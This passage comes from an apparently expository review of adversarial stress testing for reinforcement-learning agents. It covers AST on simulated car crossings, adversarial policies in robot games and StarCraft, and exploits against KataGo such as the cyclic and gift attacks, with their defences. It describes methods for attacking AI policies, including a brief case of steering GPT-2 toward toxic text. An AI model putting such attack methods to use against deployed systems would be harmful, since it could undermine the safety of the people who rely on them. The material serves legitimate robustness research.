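*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The car braked for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone still on the pavement.

The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. In the first scenario, a single pedestrian started two metres from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian started four metres away. The third had two pedestrians walking towards each other. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

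| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search. This holds in the first and third scenarios, but in the second, deep learning needed 43% as many. For tree search, they also multiplied the average number of steps in a single run by 100, the number of runs they consider necessary for confidence in the result. A single tree-search run in the second scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average. The network also had the advantage of seeing the simulator's state, while tree search had only its own history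 of seeds.

The higher rewards are stronger evidence for deep learning, but they do not measure likelihood exactly. Koren and colleagues scored each disturbance as −log(1 + M), where M is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, ten disturbances of one standard deviation are far more likely than one of ten. Their formula gives the ten small disturbances a total of −6.9 and the large one −2.4, so the less likely path scores higher. The formula also penalises small amounts of noise heavily, and tree search can hardly avoid them because it draws its noise from random seeds. With the noise set to zero, tree search's rewards improved to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than the network's.

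Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third scenarios, because the pedestrian had moved into the car's path, and they saw no lesson in them for the car's designers. In the second scenario, the car was at fault for not monitoring the area beyond the kerb. The adversary's reward counted every collision equally, so it did not steer the search towards this more useful failure.

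### Long episodes and missing signals

AST's basic reward gives the adversary little guidance until it has found a failure. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, and the log-likelihood term penalises each one, so the adversary may learn to do nothing unusual. Suppose a collision requires five particular disturbances to a pedestrian, each with a probability of 1 in 100. About one in ten billion random episodes would contain all five. If the tester halves the time step, the same push on the pedestrian may take ten such disturbances, and the chance falls to 1 in 10²⁰.

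A distance heuristic helps, but some failures have no obvious measure of closeness. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for video games with very rare rewards. It keeps a pool of the situations it has reached, returns to one by replaying the disturbances that led there, and explores from that point. It more often chooses situations that it has rarely visited or that have led to good results. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer labelled each situation by its step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance.

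They compared it with tree search and deep reinforcement learning on three versions of the crossing, with 100 iterations for each method.

| Version | Distance heuristic | Steps | Methods that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | All three |
| Medium | No | 50 | Tree search and Go-Explore |
| Hard | No | 100 | Go-Explore only |

The medium and hard versions start from the same positions and both last five seconds. The hard version only divides the time into smaller steps, so the physical situation is equally dangerous in both. Yet a tester who relied on tree search would have reported failures in one and none in the other. This was a small experiment with a single driving program, and a longer search might have changed the result.

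Deep learning found the most likely collision in the easy version, and tree search found a more likely one than Go-Explore in the medium version. Koren and Kochenderfer then used each collision as a demonstration for the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from a point near the end of the failing episode and moves the starting point back in stages, so that training never requires a long search for a failure. The algorithm improved the results of all three methods.

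### What the agent finds at the start

The starting conditions also limit what the adversary can find. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) varied five of these conditions at the crossing: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position and both speeds. They split each range in half, which gave 32 regions, and ran a separate search from the centre of each. Tree search found collisions in 21 regions, and two kinds of neural network found them in 29 and 30.

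They also trained one network on random starting points from the whole space. This network found collisions in all 32 regions when it sampled throughout each one, including a collision more likely than any the methods had found from the centre points. It found collisions in only 25 regions when restricted to the centre points, so the extra coverage came from starting elsewhere. Using a finer grid instead would be impractical, since even three divisions per quantity would require 243 separate searches.

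An adversary that acts only at the start can do severe damage with ordinary objects. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested agents on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One agent controlled both cooks. Before the game began, the adversary could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or some onions in an empty pot. All these situations can arise in normal play, and the objects stay there until a cook moves them.

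The adversary had white-box access. It used recorded games and the policy's gradients to estimate which objects would make the agent's usual actions less likely, and it discarded arrangements the agent had often encountered. The table averages Wang and Liu's scores over six kitchens.

| Training | No changes | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
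| Hardened against small input changes (RADIAL) | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's defence (BAT) | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes cost the ordinary agents 88% of their score, so most of the damage didn't require an adversary. The objects seldom blocked the cooks' usual routes, and an agent that carried on as before could often have done well. Wang and Liu attribute the failures to unfamiliarity. Consistent with this, they found that random changes did more harm when arrangements the agents had often seen were excluded. Hardening agents against small changes in the input helped much less than giving them practice with different starting states.

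BAT first trains the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of both. The first stage matters because an agent that scores almost nothing has no rewards to learn from. Even with BAT, the adversary's changes cut the agent's score by more than half. More damaging arrangements may exist, because the adversary relied on a linear estimate and on the assumption that its changes would persist throughout the game. Wang and Liu tested only this two-dimensional game and left three-dimensional and real settings to future work.

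### Causes that the simulator leaves out

An adversary free to disturb the simulator at every step can find failures that would never happen outside it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests of ship collision avoidance. Earlier adversaries set another ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, and they found collisions in which that ship kept turning towards its target or manoeuvred implausibly hard. A later version could choose only waypoints, and had to wait until the ship neared one before choosing the next. Its routes were more realistic, but it found only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues kept the waypoints and gave the adversary a second ship. This let it exploit a known weakness of the system under test, which responded to only one threatening ship at a time.

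A crude simulator can also produce failures that would not occur in an accurate one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, call these spurious and treat failures from the crude simulator only as candidates. They search the crude simulator first, then use the backward algorithm to look for a similar failure in the accurate one, giving up on a candidate after five consecutive stages without a failure. In one test, the crude simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. A direct search of the accurate simulator took 46,800 steps to find a collision, while the two-stage method took 57,200 steps in the crude simulator and then 2,840 in the accurate one. The method therefore saves time only if steps in the crude simulator are sufficiently faster. Because it starts from failures that the crude simulator can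 produce, it is also less likely to find failures caused by something only the accurate simulator includes.

Newer methods replace some of the simulation with predictions. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a predictive model on the log of the agent's own training and uses it to choose which tests to run in the real simulator, where a single test can take tens of seconds. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, predict failures from a proxy system and correct the predictions with a limited number of tests on the target system. On driving and robot tasks, their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. Such predictions especially need checking on extreme cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about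 rare extremes, where failures are usually found.

No search method can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. In the ACAS X tests, a pilot could fly against an instruction for five seconds but never ignore it altogether, and the sensors never gave a wrong reading. The tests therefore couldn't find a near-collision that depended on a pilot ignoring an instruction or on a sensor error. The starting positions also affected which failures the tests found. Sharp turns contributed to failures with two aircraft but not with three, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the model that placed the three aircraft in a ring, all heading for the centre.

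Leaving something out of a simulator can also distort the estimated likelihood of the failures that remain. Real pilots receive a traffic alert before any instruction, which makes them less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards each other. The simulator omitted the effect of these alerts, so Lee and colleagues judged that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implied.

The usual assumption that disturbances are independent from one step to the next can hide a likely failure. Suppose a car crashes after its distance sensor reads two standard deviations too far for 50 steps. A model with independent, normally distributed noise treats these as 50 separate errors and rates the path e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely as one without noise. But a single calibration fault could cause all 50 readings, and perhaps one car in a thousand has such a fault. AST would rank this path below almost any other collision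 unless the designer added the fault to the simulator's state and gave it its own probability.

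## What does controlling another agent reveal?

An adversary that controls another agent can influence what the target observes only through that agent's actions, so every observation it causes is physically possible. In a financial market, for example, a trader can send orders that appear in a rival program's data feed, but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether controlling another agent is enough to defeat a well-trained one. Their adversary had only black-box access to the target but could play against it an unlimited number of times. They chose zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because in a cooperative task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

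### Winning from the floor

The games were contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo, a wrestler wins by staying upright after the other falls. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The targets had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps.

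The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as their targets. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each match. The table gives the share of matches that a normal opponent and the adversary each won against one target in each game, using figures from a talk by Gleave and colleagues.

| Game | Adversary's role | Normal opponent | Adversary |
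|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo with humanoids | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

The winning blocker and goalkeeper never stood up. They lay contorted on the ground without touching the target, which still failed to cross the line or score.

In Sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One target fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle the adversary, but against the other two targets the adversary did worse than normal opponents. In the original game, a robot that fell before anyone touched it drew the match. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss, which made it possible to win without contact.

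The attack mostly failed in a version of Sumo with four-legged "ants", where the adversary won at most 12% of matches. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary influencing fewer values in the target's observations, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. The result fits their explanation but can't establish it, because ants differ from humanoids in other ways, such as having four legs, which may make them harder to topple.

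*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent replication by the Safe RL Team, found the same pattern with different win rates. Its adversary won 71% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and had no success against ants. Against the three humanoid wrestlers, it won 70%, 12% and 36% of matches.

### Blinding the target

The adversary might win by getting in the target's way or by making the target act badly when it sees the adversary. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the target by replacing its reading of the opponent's joints with a fixed value typical of the start of a match. They left the target's policy and the adversary unchanged. If the adversary were winning by obstruction, masking should not help the target.

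| Runner | Wins against normal blocker | Wins against adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary, so the adversary had not been winning by physically stopping it. In the formulas for the delivery robot, a rival's move enters p, the probability of the next state. Here the harm occurs one step later, when the policy π takes that state as input. The runner's sensors are accurate and its task is easier than usual because its opponent is lying on the floor, but it still chooses the wrong actions.

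The test also shows that the failure was avoidable, because a runner that ignores the blocker wins nearly every time. Adaptive stress testing finds many collisions without evidence that they were avoidable.

The Overcooked agents failed in a similar way when harmless objects appeared on the counters, but random changes caused most of the damage. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches. Kick and Defend is less clear, since such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

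Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the target's network during normal matches. Under this model, the activity during matches against the adversary was the least likely of all. Random opponents caused activity that was only slightly more likely, but the runner beat them easily, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses. The adversary had found particular unfamiliar positions that made the runner fail.

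The causal evidence is strongest for You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but Safe RL Team reproduced the benefit of masking only in that game. In the other games, the target observes its opponent's position relative to its own. Safe RL Team kept that value constant, so the opponent seemed to move with the target, which then played badly against everyone. They believe the original study corrected the value for the target's own movement.

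The results also form a cycle in which the normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the unmasked runner. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors and suggests it as a reason self-play left the targets vulnerable, since self-play assumes that players can be ranked from worst to best. If self-play had reached an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy, no new blocker could have won more often than the old one.

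### A second weakness behind the first

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it for another 20 million steps, with half the matches against the adversary that had beaten it and half against a normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to 11%, and the runner became only slightly worse against normal opponents. But a new adversary, trained from scratch against the retrained runner, won 88% of its matches.

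The new adversary tripped the runner up instead of flailing on the ground. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, because it no longer lost to an opponent that never touched it. But the new adversary also beat the original runner in 76% of matches. The original runner therefore already had this weakness, and the first search missed it even though the adversary's body, role and permitted actions were the same. A successful attack can hide other failure modes, because an adversary that already wins most of its matches can gain little from finding another way to win.

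The mix of opponents used in retraining also matters. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues retrained a target on its matches with an adversary. The target learned to beat the adversary but could no longer beat ordinary opponents.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that earlier defences failed because the target met too few kinds of adversary, so they trained targets against a population of opponents in two simple games. New adversaries then needed more training to exploit the targets, and larger populations gave more protection. These results don't show that the targets have no weaknesses left.

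### Knowing more about the target

The adversaries described so far treated the target as part of the environment. Wu and colleagues trained an adversary that builds a model of the target from the target's observations and actions. The adversary uses this model to predict how its own moves would change the target's next action, and an explanation technique estimates how much attention the target gives the adversary at each moment. Training favours the moves that change the target's action most and gives more weight to moments of high attention.

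In the simulated robot games, this adversary won 60% of matches on average, compared with 50% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. It reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training iterations, while their method took 20 million. Both adversaries could make the same moves, so the improvement came from searching the same attack space better.

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, let adversaries read the target's internals. They trained 20 targets to play a simulated football game and attacked each with four kinds of adversary. The first was a black-box control. The second could read the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing. The third could read the activations in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth everything. The two that read the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the control did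 after 50 million, and all three white-box adversaries finished ahead of the control.

In principle, this access should not change the best possible attack. Because the target has no memory, it computes its internals from the current game state, which the black-box adversary also observes, so they contain no new information. The access does give the adversary a ready-made summary of the features that matter to the target. The control had the same attacks available but needed ten times as much training to do as well, so a black-box test that stops early can make a target look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about audits, and note that developers usually have white-box access while outside attackers do not.

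White-box adversaries had a smaller advantage in two other experiments by Casper and colleagues. In one, adversaries were trained to make GPT-2, a small language model, produce toxic text by altering its activations, which goes beyond acting in a shared world. Those that could also read the activations learned faster, but those that could not had caught up by the end of training. In the other, using white-box adversaries to harden a simulated running robot showed no clear benefit over using black-box ones.

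### Partial control of an agent

An attacker who hijacks a robot may not control it all the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this with a budget λ, the probability that the adversary chooses the agent's move at each step. Otherwise the agent follows its normal policy, so it makes move b in state s with probability

(1 − λ) · π_normal(b | s) + λ · π_adversary(b | s).

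Setting λ to 1 gives the attack of Gleave and colleagues, and setting it to 0 gives no attack. For rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues proved that the adversary can change the target's value by at most 2λ/(1 − γ)². This bound grows with the horizon, since a longer task gives the adversary more opportunities, but it is loose. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000λ, but the target's value cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when λ is below 0.005.

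Their experiments used much larger budgets, in sumo matches between many-legged robots. They also hardened targets by training them against an adversary that learned much faster, so that each target always practised against something close to the worst attack on its current policy. For small problems in which the policy is a lookup table, they proved that this method converges on the most robust policy. The results table gives the attacker's score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

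| Target | Attack with λ = 0.3 | Attack with λ = 0.7 | Attack with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Hardened at λ = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Hardened at λ = 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Hardened at λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A tester who allowed only 30% control would have found the unhardened target slightly weaker than the attacker, although a fully controlled opponent could beat it heavily. At each attack budget, the target hardened at that budget concedes the least. Training against the weakest adversary leaves the largest gap, 0.71 when the attacker has full control, while training against the strongest makes the target only slightly worse against weaker attacks. The scores don't show whether the adversary confused the target or simply wrestled better. Determining that would take something like the masking test.

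Restricting the adversary's control is still useful for testing. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries behave so strangely that a still image is enough to recognize them. Liu and colleagues compared a partial-control adversary (λ = 0.2) with a full-control adversary that won equally often, and matches against the partial-control adversary stayed much closer to normal play. The failures it causes are therefore closer to situations the target might meet without an attack.

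### Bystanders

All these adversaries were the target's opponents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead used bystanders as adversaries. They were third-party units in battles in the video game StarCraft II and other cars in a driving simulator. The StarCraft units could not harm the target's army directly. The targets had trained among third-party units that moved at random.

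A bystander can't use the negative of the target's reward, because it has no access to that reward and may see only part of the scene. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded the bystander for damage to the target and delays to its task. A neural network estimated these rewards at each step from the bystander's limited view and was trained on the result at the end of each episode.

| Task | Target's success, no attack | Target's success, under attack |
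|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three target cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one target car | 72% | 28% |

These are very large drops for adversaries that take no part in the contest, and they show that testing only with opponents leaves out an important part of the attack space. The cause of the failures is less certain, because the win rates don't distinguish obstruction from the kind of confusion that masking revealed in the runner. A reward for delay encourages a bystander to block the way, and three hostile cars on a highway can obstruct even a good driver.

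On one StarCraft map, retraining raised the target's success under attack from 0% to 80%, but cut its success without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, kept the single soldier's success under attack at 82%. That success rate fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and trained them again.

### Limits of the role

This kind of attack requires another agent in the target's environment that the adversary can control. That agent's body and the rules of the task limit what the adversary can try, so the low win rate against ants doesn't show that the ants would cope with a faulty sensor or a slippery floor. Gleave and colleagues also noted that they studied a single family of games, that their targets were trained only by self-play, and that the adversary's actions very directly affected what the target observed. *Adversarial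 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later extended the attack beyond that family of games to the board game Go.

What an adversary finds also depends on how much it can see. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) trains adversaries that observe only part of an environment with many agents. Its method beat the three alternatives in 78% of the scenarios that used MADDPG, a standard algorithm for training several agents together. When there are many agents, the designer must also decide which ones to corrupt.

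The tendency to settle on one exploit is harder to correct, because the adversary's reward usually measures only how often it wins. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each target and reported the best, which helps to find a strong attack but discards information about different ones. One response is to reward the adversary for exploring unfamiliar behaviour. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another, which is to redesign the adversary's reward during training and concentrate on the moments when a mistake by the target would harm it most. Gleave calls an attack's result a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. For the retrained runner, the old adversary gave a bound of 11%, and the new one raised it to 88%.

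## Do different attack surfaces expose different failures in the same agent?

One team attacked the Go program KataGo by altering the positions it had to play from, and another by training an opponent against it. Both found mistakes that an amateur would avoid, but the mistakes were of different kinds.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point beside it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. The network estimates the probability of winning from a position and rates each possible move, and the search then looks ahead along the promising moves before KataGo chooses one. Researchers measure the amount of search by the number of positions KataGo examines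 per move, which they call simulations or visits.

### Adding stones to a position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour. The extra stones are actually on the board, so this attack changes the true state, as the onions and dishes did in Overcooked.

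An image attack can limit how much each pixel changes, but every added stone is visible. Lan and colleagues therefore limited the added stones' effect on the game. They used a strong version of KataGo (800 simulations per move) as an "examiner" that estimates the probability V(s) of winning from position s. An added stone counts as meaningless if it changes this probability by at most 0.1 compared with passing. It must also lie in territory that one player already controls. Since the examiner's estimate for the altered position s′ might also be wrong, they made it consider the best move from the original position as a hint.

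The attack can succeed in two ways. In a value attack, the target's estimate v is within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and wrong by at least 0.5 after it. In a policy attack, the target switches from a sound move to one that lowers its probability of winning by at least 0.5, even though the sound move would still have worked.

An average game gives about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts. They searched each game backwards from its last move, because a stone that matters late in the game usually matters earlier as well, when more of the board is open. Once the search finds that a stone on some point would matter, it skips that stone in all earlier positions. The other shortcut follows from the definitions. If |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, then

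|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4.

The examiner has already computed V(s), so checking this condition takes only one quick evaluation by the target. This check eliminates more than 99% of candidates and never discards a successful value attack. The whole method is usually over 100 times faster than checking everything.

The table gives results for 19 games that the program AlphaGo Zero played against itself. A game counts as a success if the search finds at least one vulnerable position in it.

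| KataGo's simulations | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo with 50 simulations played a losing move in 58% of the games. But the detailed results list losing moves in 68% (13 games) and wrong estimates in 58% (11 games).

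In one example, Black could win a large group of white stones with a single move at the bottom of the board. After Lan and colleagues added two stones far from the fight, KataGo moved to save four black stones instead. The network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and it seems to rely too heavily on the latest one. When the latest move in the record was a nearby white one, even the network without search found the right reply. Lan and colleagues then averaged the network's move ratings over two orderings of the recent moves. This reduced the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on the network from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%.

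Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm that the target's new move was bad in all policy attacks on a network without search, but in only 70% of policy attacks on a program that used search, whose mistakes were subtler.

### Training an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues limited their adversary to the moves of an ordinary player, placing a stone or passing. During training, it could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. It also used tree search, with KataGo's network predicting KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

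The first exploit depended on a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then remove "dead" stones, which their owner could not have saved, before they count territory. KataGo's developers had trained and configured it to use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the territory KataGo controlled elsewhere. KataGo was far ahead by ordinary standards and passed without capturing those stones. The adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for the territory containing them.

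The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary still loses under realistic judging. That is a fair criticism of the exploit as a test of Go skill, but KataGo did lose under the rules it had trained on.

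Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The old adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When they repeated the attack, the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. An amateur would have avoided this by first capturing the adversary's weak stones inside the ring.

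This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 97.3% against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness. The first search had converged on the easier exploit, much as the blocker in You Shall Not Pass had. Finding the cyclic exploit took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

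More search helps KataGo only gradually. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of games under standard conditions. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The adversary had therefore found a general misjudgement that a person can exploit, rather than merely memorising a lucky sequence of moves.

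### A local blunder and a misjudged group

Neither attack could have found everything the other did. In every position that Lan and colleagues built, the player about to move has just wasted a turn by passing or placing a meaningless stone, which an opponent can't force KataGo to do. Conversely, adding one or two stones to a recorded game can't create a ring across half the board unless the game already contains most of one.

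Wang and colleagues criticise the altered positions on these grounds. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This objection is strong if KataGo is playing a match, but many people use KataGo to analyse games, and they can give it any legal position, including one in which a weak player has just wasted a turn. The altered positions are a reasonable test for that use.

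Search also affects the two failures differently. One-stone policy attacks succeeded in every game at 5 simulations and in 21% at 50, while the cyclic attack still worked at 10 million visits. The added stones probably make the network overlook a good move, which the search can correct by trying that move. In the cyclic games, the network wrongly evaluates whether the ring is safe, and it repeats this error in the future positions it evaluates during the search. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture.

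The success rates don't show which surface is more dangerous. Lan and colleagues gave KataGo at most 50 simulations, and the two teams may have attacked different versions. The rates also measure different things, since Lan and colleagues found at least one vulnerable position in 68% of games, while the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games. At 50 simulations, each search for two-stone policy attacks needed about 90,000 evaluations by the target and 42,000 by the examiner, and the search had to be repeated for every game. The cyclic adversary took a lot of compute to train but could then play any number of games. McMahan and colleagues avoided these problems by testing every attack on the same policy, but their lava grid is far simpler than Go.

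The difference in the kind of failure is more certain. A newer version of KataGo or a deeper search might remove either weakness, but an opponent still couldn't make KataGo's moves for it with either change.

### Where the adversary starts

Even on a single surface, the adversary's starting point affects what it finds. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions of KataGo with the same method. By then KataGo's developer had added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training, and the original cyclic adversary no longer worked.

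Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo. One started from an adversary that already used the cyclic attack, and learned a new variant that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved when it could first beat KataGo at a single visit but had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found a different exploit, the "gift", and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

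In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule makes illegal. A person would avoid the problem by not offering the stones.

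The two adversaries had the same target and the same permitted moves, so the attack space can't explain why they found different exploits. The difference probably comes from their starting points, although their training schedules also differed and the cyclic adversary used more than twice as much computing in total. Starting from a successful attack gives the search a head start, but it also keeps the search close to a failure the tester already knows about.

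But starting from an early checkpoint doesn't guarantee a new failure. When Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary from the same checkpoint against another hardened version of KataGo, it again learned to attack a ring. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and KataGo eventually fills the last empty point beside its own group. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists this "atari" attack as a qualitatively new strategy alongside the gift attack, while the paper classes it as cyclic. The number of failure modes found therefore depends partly on how finely the tester divides them.

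The gift attack is also less robust than the best cyclic attacks, as its win rate falls faster when KataGo searches more. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic one. This may be because the cyclic attack exploits KataGo's largest weakness, but most of the adversaries also started from a network already trained to use that attack.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and the hardened version in the atari experiment came from the second. The first, from KataGo's developer, starts a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games from positions that people have built around ring-shaped groups. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. While it was being trained, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against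 itself.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network used in KataGo. A convolutional network builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

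| Defence | New adversary | Adversary's wins (target's visits) | Adversary's computing, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, from the final round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Atari, from the early checkpoint | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
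| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The share is so high for the transformer because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the computing used to train the adversary's starting network. The extra training against the transformer took less computing than the transformer's own training.

All three defences failed against a new adversary, although the final version of the second lost only a few percent of games to adversaries from earlier rounds. The cyclic attack had carried over quickly from low to high visits against the original KataGo, whereas the atari adversary stalled at a 4% win rate against this defence even after 1,401 GPU-days. The defence therefore made attacks take more compute without removing the weakness. The rings in successive rounds look much alike to a person and are equally easy to handle, but the program's defence against one often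 failed on the next.

The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that practises only against itself may seldom explore the positions this adversary creates.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates that explanation. It compares a small convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. The convolutional network's losses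 suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness either. Perhaps large rings are too rare in both human and self-play games, although these networks were also much smaller than KataGo's.

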